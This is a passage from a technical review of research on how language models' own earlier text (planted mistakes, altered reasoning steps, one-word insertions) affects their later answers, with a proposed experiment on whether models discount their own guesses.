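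| Model | No earlier reply | Two copies of the reply | Five copies of the reply | User's suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 39 | 18 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 34 | 8 | 28 |

Coding gave similar results. In 50 attempts at each of five problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 13, 3, 27, 45 and 8 different programs. After five turns containing a correct sample solution, it wrote 1, 1, 1, 4 and 16. Variety fell on the first four problems but rose on the last.

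In the open-ended test, the planted reply was a sound one that the model had written itself, so poor accuracy on unfamiliar text hardly explains the narrowing. Five identical replies in a row are unusual, but Gemini's variety had already fallen by a third after two. The delusion account predicts narrowing, because a person who has twice answered a question in the same words will probably do so again.

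But that prediction need not be false. As in the example of the two authors who write x's and y's, a model can use its earlier output to stay consistent without making a mistake about anything outside the text. The narrowing shows that correct output influences what comes next, which is necessary for the delusion, but it doesn't show a false belief. A preference for repeating earlier text could also produce it without any inference.

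### Training on planted mistakes

Nam and colleagues trained three small models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to questions whose context contained planted mistakes. Compared with the same training without planted mistakes, this raised accuracy, averaged over models and tasks, by 43 percent when the assistant's earlier turns were wrong and by 60 percent when the user's suggestion was wrong.

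Results varied widely around these averages. After three planted mistakes, Gemma-2-2B scored 29 percent with the ordinary training and 69.5 percent with the other kind on a test of reasoning about other people's thoughts. On logical questions, Qwen3-4B scored about 58.5 percent with either kind of training.

Both accounts can also explain these gains, but a simpler possible explanation is that the model learned to avoid repeating any answer it sees, which would earn more reward if the earlier answers in training were always wrong.

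The improvement didn't necessarily carry over to conversations where the models had to correct their own failed attempts. Nam and colleagues point out that this is harder, because a model that fails without a planted mistake may not be able to solve the problem at all. Its own mistakes may also mislead it more than planted ones do.

### Altered steps in a chain of reasoning

Researchers can also plant a mistake in the middle of a single answer. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) let a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, had another model insert an error, and returned the text for the first model to finish. In a second version, a different model wrote the opening. The table shows the percentage of school-level arithmetic problems solved.

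| Model | No inserted error | Error in the model's own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

Some models corrected the error openly, for instance by writing that the problem gives a 30 percent discount, not 50. R1, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, recovered almost completely. Who had written the opening made little difference for most models.

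The exception was QwQ, another reasoning model, which solved 66.4 percent after its own opening and 24.0 percent after another model's. Silver and colleagues think that QwQ's self-checking depends on a familiar style. This result is some of the clearest evidence in these experiments that unfamiliar text can do harm, as exposure bias predicts. The delusion account could also explain the result if the foreign style suggests an author who doesn't check their work. To decide between the two explanations, an experimenter would need openings that are equally unfamiliar to QwQ but differ in how carefully their authors seem to work.

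In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that a model had solved correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, removed everything after that step and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B then reached a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3 percent on general knowledge questions and 40.9 percent on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The type of change mattered much less than the difficulty of the problem. Altered numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5 percent of cases on hard arithmetic, and verbal changes did so in 6.5 percent on school arithmetic. Another model, trained on a reasoning model's output, followed the altered steps less often.

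These results differ sharply from those of Silver and colleagues, who found that Gemma 2 27B solved only 12.1 percent of the same kind of school problem after an inserted error. Both groups changed numbers and operations, so the harm must depend heavily on what the experimenters change and where, and neither figure measures how well models recover in general.

We would expect this link with difficulty if a model weighs a written step against its own calculation. Suppose written steps are correct 90 percent of the time, and a fresh calculation disagrees with the step, but one of the two results must be right. If the model's calculations are right 99 percent of the time, the odds are 11 to 1 in favour of the new result. At 60 percent, they are 6 to 1 in favour of the written step. Following the step on a hard problem is then reasonable, unless the model has overestimated the step's reliability.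 Exposure bias also predicts more harm on hard problems, since a model that can barely solve a problem from clean text is more likely to fail when the text contains a mistake.

### When the planted text is unfamiliar

The main weakness of planted histories is that the model didn't write them. Jia and Mu observe that no model would write some of their inserted steps on its own, such as a sudden confident statement that the answer is clearly option B. A loss of accuracy after such text could come from exposure bias, even if the experimenter meant to test how a model treats its own output. Unnatural wording can also make planted errors easier to notice than a model's own, and Silver and colleagues warn that their experiment may therefore overstate how well models recover.

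Planted text can also be evidence of what the experimenter knew, unlike a name that the model samples at random. When an experimenter types "Maxwell" into the assistant's turn, the model observes the name rather than generating it, and a model that could tell the difference would be right to treat the name as such evidence. These experiments test the delusion only if the model treats planted text as it would treat its own, which depends on whether it recognises its own output.

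Some experiments reduce the problem. For coding and most of the shape problems, Nam and colleagues planted the model's own most common mistake, but in a conversation they had constructed. GPT-OSS-20B wrote all of its repeated drafts itself, but the prompt presented them as solutions to be checked.

A more direct experiment would start from mistakes that a model makes by chance. The experimenter could run the model many times on one problem, stop each run after the same step, and pair runs that got the step right with runs that got it wrong. The problem's difficulty couldn't explain a later difference within a pair, since both runs are on the same problem, and both contain only the model's own words. The experimenter would still have to match the probabilities the model assigned to the two steps, because a rare mistake could be unfamiliar to the model even though the model wrote it.

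## Tests of whether models treat their own text as evidence

A planted mistake can worsen later output in several ways, so its effect is only indirect evidence of what a model infers from its own words. Other experiments examine that inference directly. In some, a model generates data, reads the data back and makes a prediction. In others, researchers change a single harmless word in the model's own turn, or test whether the model can tell its own text from someone else's.

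### The average over many runs

Suppose a learner has seen 50 tosses of a bent coin, 15 of them heads. If it started with every bias equally likely, it now gives heads a probability of 16/52, or 30.8 percent. It generates the next toss using that probability. If it writes heads, its probability of heads on the following toss rises to 17/53, or 32.1 percent. If it writes tails, that probability falls to 16/53, or 30.2 percent. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, these two predictions still average 30.8 percent, as the martingale property described earlier requires.

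After 100 made-up tosses, an individual run's prediction will typically be about 5 percentage points above or below 30.8 percent. If the coin is real, that change is a delusion, because nobody has tossed the coin again. The average across runs is still 30.8 percent, so a model can pass a martingale test and have an auto-suggestive delusion.

Falck and colleagues ran such tests on Llama 2, Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some cases, GPT-4. They made two checks, each comparing the models' output with the range of results a Bayesian learner would produce. The first was whether the average outcome late in a run matched the average at the start. The second was whether, after writing heads, a model was as likely to write heads many tosses later as on the next toss. A model that tends to copy its last result, but is soon unaffected by it, could pass the first check but would fail the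 second.

| What the models read | What they generated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 coin tosses | 25 more | Mostly within the Bayesian range, but GPT-4 fell outside it for two of three coins |
| 50 coin tosses | 100 more | More frequent departures |
| 100 numbers from a bell curve | 50 more | Clear departures by every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| 80 patient records listing a symptom and a disease | 40 more | Departures by both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

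Falck and colleagues conclude that these models don't learn from examples in a Bayesian way. They also point out that any approximate learner will slip if the run is long enough. If the chance of a slip is 1 percent per toss, the chance of at least one is 22 percent over 25 tosses and 63 percent over 100. The failures in long runs therefore look more like accumulating inaccuracy, as in exposure bias, than like a false belief about the coin.

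Testing whether the models counted their own tosses as data requires measuring how much the share of heads varies between runs. Falck and colleagues measured this spread, and for Mistral and the larger GPT-3 it was close to that of a Bayesian learner. This is weak evidence that the models learned from their own tosses, because chance alone makes the share of heads vary. With 50 real tosses of a fair coin and 25 generated ones, a learner that ignored its own tosses would show a spread only about 17 percent smaller than the Bayesian learner's.

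Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, reply that a model can fail these tests and still predict almost as well as a Bayesian learner. They gave two Qwen2.5 models 256 symbols from a random source and compared the models' next prediction with the Bayesian one. For two possible symbols, the excess loss was 0.020 bits in the smaller model and 0.011 in the larger. For four symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022. (These figures include a small adjustment that kept every symbol's probability above zero.)

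The two results are compatible. If a gap of 0.020 bits per symbol persisted for 100 more symbols, it would add up to 2 bits. By the chain rule described earlier, that is enough for a fault that a Bayesian learner never commits to occur in up to 75 percent of runs. Chlon and colleagues also supplied the symbols, so their experiment measures how well the models learn from given data but does not test how they treat symbols they generate.

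### Repeated answers and chains of reasoning

Multiple-choice questions are closer to ordinary use than coin tosses. In the repeated-answer experiments by Kim and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B wrote one answer letter per line with its earlier letters still in the context, and the early shift in its average probabilities lasted about five answers. On a common-sense test, 50 percent of the answers from these long runs were correct, compared with 78 percent when the model answered normally.

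Kim and colleagues then added to the prompt five answers that the model had given to the same question in separate conversations. The shift shrank and accuracy returned to 78 percent. Those five answers were also the model's own, so reading its own answers can't fully explain the drop in accuracy. The odd task of listing answers probably contributed, which would be a form of exposure bias. The added answers also came from normal attempts at the question, so the model had good reason to rely on them.

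Further training on the model's own repeated answers also reduced the shift, by teaching the model to make its early predictions match its later ones. Kim and colleagues caution that this training stabilises a model's beliefs whether or not they are correct.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to chains of reasoning in *Martingale Score*. (This is a different group from the one that tested exposure bias and self-recovery in 2021.) They asked six models to reason about future events, debatable opinions from an internet forum, and whether a conference should accept a paper. A separate model, GPT-4o, scored from 0 to 1 how much confidence each chain expressed at successive steps. The researchers then checked whether the confidence at one step predicted how it changed at the next.

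A Bayesian reasoner's starting confidence shouldn't predict how that confidence will change. Someone who gives an event a 70 percent chance may move up or down as they think, but if they could predict that they would move up, they should have started higher. The Martingale Score is the slope of a line that predicts the change in confidence from the starting confidence. With a slope of 0.1, two questions that start at 30 and 70 percent are predicted to be 44 points apart after one step instead of 40.

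The slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and type of question. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for conference papers and 0.103 for debatable opinions. Telling the models to think critically hardly changed the slope. On forecasts, combinations with a slope further from zero tended to be less accurate, but no such link appeared for conference papers.

The models received no new information while they reasoned about a forecast, so their growing confidence must have come from their own text. This sounds like auto-suggestive delusion, but an ideal model with the delusion would have a slope of zero, just like the coin learner. Inaccuracy or style could produce a positive slope. An essay arguing for an opinion usually sounds more certain at the end than at the beginning, and a model that imitated such essays perfectly would show the same pattern. Since He and colleagues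 scored expressed confidence instead of the model's own probabilities, their test can't rule out this effect of style. Random scoring errors are a less likely explanation, because they would push the slope down.

### One word in the model's own turn

Self-conditioning depends on errors in the history, but a model's answers can also shift when the history contains none. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, showed this by changing a single token. The prompt told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. The user asked a question such as "Is chess a sport?", and the experimenter put "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn. The user then asked a different question about chess, such as whether it is mainly a hobby.

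The two versions of each conversation were otherwise identical, so any difference in the second answer came from that one word. Armstrong used 120 subjects, including sports, foods, animals and professions, with six questions about each. Asking every pair of questions in both orders gave 3,600 conversations to compare for each of 22 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download).

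In 21 of the 22 models, the inserted answer changed the probability of "Yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. In the other model, one of the smallest, the average change was 71 points. Both "Yes" and "No" are ordinary survey answers, so poor accuracy on unfamiliar text hardly explains the shift.

Inference does explain it, but the inference may be correct. Suppose half of all adults consider chess a sport. Of these, 60 percent also consider it physically demanding, compared with 10 percent of the rest. Before the first answer, the chance of a "Yes" to the question about physical demands is 35 percent. It should rise to 60 percent after a "Yes" to the question about sport and fall to 10 percent after a "No". The prompt doesn't specify which adult is taking the survey. The first answer therefore determines the respondent's group, as the first symbols determine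 the author in the earlier example of A and B, and nothing outside the text makes that conclusion wrong.

Some of Armstrong's findings don't fit this explanation well. One tuned version of Qwen3-4B was more likely to answer "Yes" after an earlier "Yes" in only 12 percent of pairs. When Armstrong changed the prompt to describe a helpful assistant, the figure rose to 81 percent. A reversal across so many unrelated questions looks more like a change in a general habit of repeating or alternating answers, though a change of role could alter some conclusions about chess or politicians.

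The models' internal states also suggest a general habit. A transformer stores a long list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. Armstrong subtracted the list after "No" from the list after "Yes" to get a direction in the space of possible states. The more similar the directions for two questions, the more strongly an answer to one tended to shift the answer to the other the same way. Most of the effect depended on a single direction shared by all topics. When Armstrong held the states at an average value along this direction, at most 17 percent of the shift remained in any model, while doing the same with a random direction usually left nearly all of it.

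That shared direction partly reflects a general tendency to say yes or no. Removing it also changed answers to questions asked alone, and three of the 19 tuned models kept fewer than 80 percent of those answers. The sign of a shift depended mainly on the second question and much less on how strongly the first answer registered along the direction, whereas an inference about a particular respondent should depend on both questions. One test would be to state that a different adult will answer the second question. The shift should then disappear if it came from an inference about the respondent, but not if it came from a habit.

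Armstrong lists as a limitation that the model didn't generate the first answer. For a single word, this matters less than it seems, because a transformer's predictions depend on the tokens in its context, not on how they got there. If the model had sampled "Yes" itself, the second answer would have been the same. The insertion does matter in one respect, since the model would almost never have given some of the inserted answers.

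Three of the models came in two versions, before and after the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. The table compares the two versions of each model.

| Model | Average change in the probability of "Yes", before and after tuning | Pairs in which "Yes" made another "Yes" more likely, before and after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9 points, 9 points | 63%, 44% |
| Qwen3-4B | 7 points, 17 points | 74%, 52% |
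| Mistral-7B | 15 points, 9 points | 93%, 48% |

The change in probability shrank with tuning only in Mistral. If tuning taught models to ignore their own earlier answers, it should have shrunk in all three pairs of models. Tuning did make a second "Yes" less likely to follow a first, but three pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

### Recognising its own text

To discount its own guess, a model needs some sign that it wrote the guess. Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for such a sign in entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. Five chat models answered 20 everyday questions, and each model then read all the answers, placed in the assistant's turn. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. Asvin G. and Lindsey report that, across their experiments, a model's entropy on its own text was a quarter to a third of its entropy on other text.

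The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no such gap. Among chat models, the gap was absent at about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. Asvin G. and Lindsey could see when the gap appeared in OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model, because its developers published copies from several stages of its training. The table shows OLMo-3's entropy on its own text relative to its entropy on other models' text.

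| Latest training stage | In the assistant's turn | In the user's turn or without chat markers |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting ordinary text | About the same | About the same |
| Imitating example replies | Lower | Higher |
| Learning which of two given replies is better | Lower | Lower |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | Lower still | Lower still |

The gap appeared before reinforcement learning, the first stage in which the model trained on its own text. A model therefore doesn't need to train on its own output to recognise it.

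A model could use surprise as one clue to whether it wrote a text. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token it has just read. When a model samples from its own probabilities, the average surprise equals the entropy. Text by another writer usually has a higher average. Suppose the model repeatedly gives one word a probability of 80 percent and another 20 percent, while another writer uses the two equally often. The average surprise is 0.50 nats for the model's own samples and 0.92 nats for the other writer's words. After 20 such choices, a text by the other writer is typically about 87 times as probable under that writer's word frequencies as under the model's probabilities.

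Asvin G. and Lindsey tested the effect of surprise by adding one token at a time to a fixed text, some likely and some unlikely. With H for the entropy before the token and S for its surprise, the change in entropy roughly followed

change in H / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + b

Here, a measures how strongly the model reacts to unexpected tokens, and b is the change in its uncertainty after a token exactly as surprising as expected. The value of a was similar in base and chat models, but b was clearly negative when the chat model began a reply and close to zero otherwise. A chat model therefore tends to become more certain as it replies, even when the tokens are only as surprising as expected. Asvin G. and Lindsey also found a trace of surprise in the model's internal states, and pushing the states towards higher surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction.

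To avoid the delusion, a model would need something close to a record of how surprising its own tokens were. If it wrote "Maxwell" with a probability of 10 percent, the surprise was 2.3 nats, and a later step could use that number to treat the name as a weak guess. The experiments show that surprise affects how certain the model is about its next token, but they don't measure whether it also limits what the model concludes about who wrote the paper.

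### Greater certainty is not discounting

A model that discounted its own guesses would be less certain about the facts after reading its own text than after reading an expert's. Suppose ten candidate authors are equally likely, which gives an entropy of 2.3 nats. If the model treats "Maxwell" as an informed person's answer, it gives him a probability of 98 percent, and the entropy falls to 0.14 nats. If it treats the name as its own guess, the entropy should stay at 2.3 nats.

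The lower entropy that Asvin G. and Lindsey measured therefore isn't evidence of discounting. It isn't clear evidence of delusion either, because most tokens don't depend on a hidden fact, and a model can predict its own wording and plans without having learned anything about the world.

Chat models seem to plan their replies. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked a chat model and its base version 50 times to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and the chat model chose from fewer foods. The same happened with sports, inventions and five other subjects. They also started some replies with words the model hadn't chosen, such as "Haggis is". The chat model's later entropy was higher when this opening followed the general request for a food than when it followed a request to describe haggis, while the base model's was lower. In experiments with planted histories, a chat model may therefore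 respond differently to an opening that conflicts with its plan than to one it would have written.

Llama-3.1-70B could also report inserted openings when asked. The prompt stated that researchers had written the beginning of the model's reply in half of all cases, and asked it to judge after replying whether they had done so this time. In five subjects where short insertions reliably triggered detection, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" ranged from 56 to 99 percent. Asvin G. and Lindsey then replaced the model's stored representation of the general request with its representation of the matching specific request, so that the opening fitted what the user had apparently asked for. The probability fell to 16 percent in one subject and below 1 percent in the others.

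This replacement worked even after the reply was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. The model therefore seems to compare the request with the reply only when it is asked about the reply's origin. The comparison also didn't use the internal trace of surprise. A model may therefore be able to report that it didn't write an opening without having taken this into account while it wrote the next sentence.

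### The role label as a sign of authorship

A model can also use the label on a message to identify its own text. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* isolates the label's effect with the three-conversation probe described earlier. Of the 25 models tested, 13 had an internal signal that distinguished the assistant's message from the same text in a user or system message. Seven of these also identified the message as their own when asked who had written it. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with a probability of 77 percent for the assistant's message and at most 7 percent for the others.

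The researchers then altered the signal in six of those seven models. Removing it from the assistant's message made the models stop claiming to have written the message, and adding it to the user's message made them claim that message more often. The signal also affected more than answers to direct questions about authorship. In several models, altering it changed play in a guessing game where the correct move depended on whose message had set the secret number.

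But the models hadn't necessarily written the text in the assistant's message. The study tests whether they know which role a message belongs to, whereas the comparison by Asvin G. and Lindsey kept the role the same and changed the writer. Knowing the role isn't enough for a model to discount a guess, because the label is the same whether the assistant's message repeats a document, reports a calculation or contains a name picked almost at random.

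### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures a model's belief about a hidden fact whose correct probability is known. A test could do this with sealed crates, half containing copper and half containing tin. An inspector who opens a crate writes down the right metal 90 percent of the time. A scale then reads "heavy" for three-quarters of the copper crates and a quarter of the tin crates, and "light" for the rest. The model would learn these rates from records. Because the records would be invented, the model couldn't have read about the crates elsewhere.

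The experimenter asks the model what a new crate contains, without giving it any clue. The model writes "The crate holds copper" in about half of the runs. The experimenter then places the same sentence in the same position in two other conversations, with a note about its source. The table shows the correct probability of copper.

| Origin of the sentence | After the sentence | After the scale reads "light" |
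|---|---|---|
| The model wrote it without any clue, and there is no note | 50% | 25% |
| According to a note, a coin toss chose the metal | 50% | 25% |
| According to a note, an inspector had opened the crate | 90% | 75% |

The two conversations with notes show how the model treats a known guess and a known report. If the model gives copper a probability of 90 percent after its own sentence, it is treating its guess as an inspector's report, whereas 50 percent means it is discounting the guess. If it gives 90 percent in all three conversations, that would suggest it is copying or failing to use the notes. Exposure bias gives no reason to expect an error in favour of whichever metal the model named, because the sentences are ordinary and the experimenter would repeat all three conversations with tin.

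A partial clue would make the test more realistic. If a document makes copper 70 percent likely and the model then writes a sentence naming copper, the probability should stay at 70 percent, because the sentence adds no evidence to the document. If the model treated its sentence as an inspector's independent report, the probability would rise to 95 percent.

The experimenter should insert sentences that name the same metal in another model's style, or that conflict with the model's plan, and choose the metal by a coin toss each time. Inserting the model's exact sentence without a note would reveal nothing new, because the context would be identical. The correct probability is still 50 percent. If sentences in the model's own style shift its belief less than sentences in another model's style do, the model is using recognition to discount its own guesses. If they shift it more, the extra certainty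 that Asvin G. and Lindsey measured also applies to facts. Running the test on the published checkpoints of OLMo-3 would show whether discounting appears at the same stage of training as recognition, later, or not at all.
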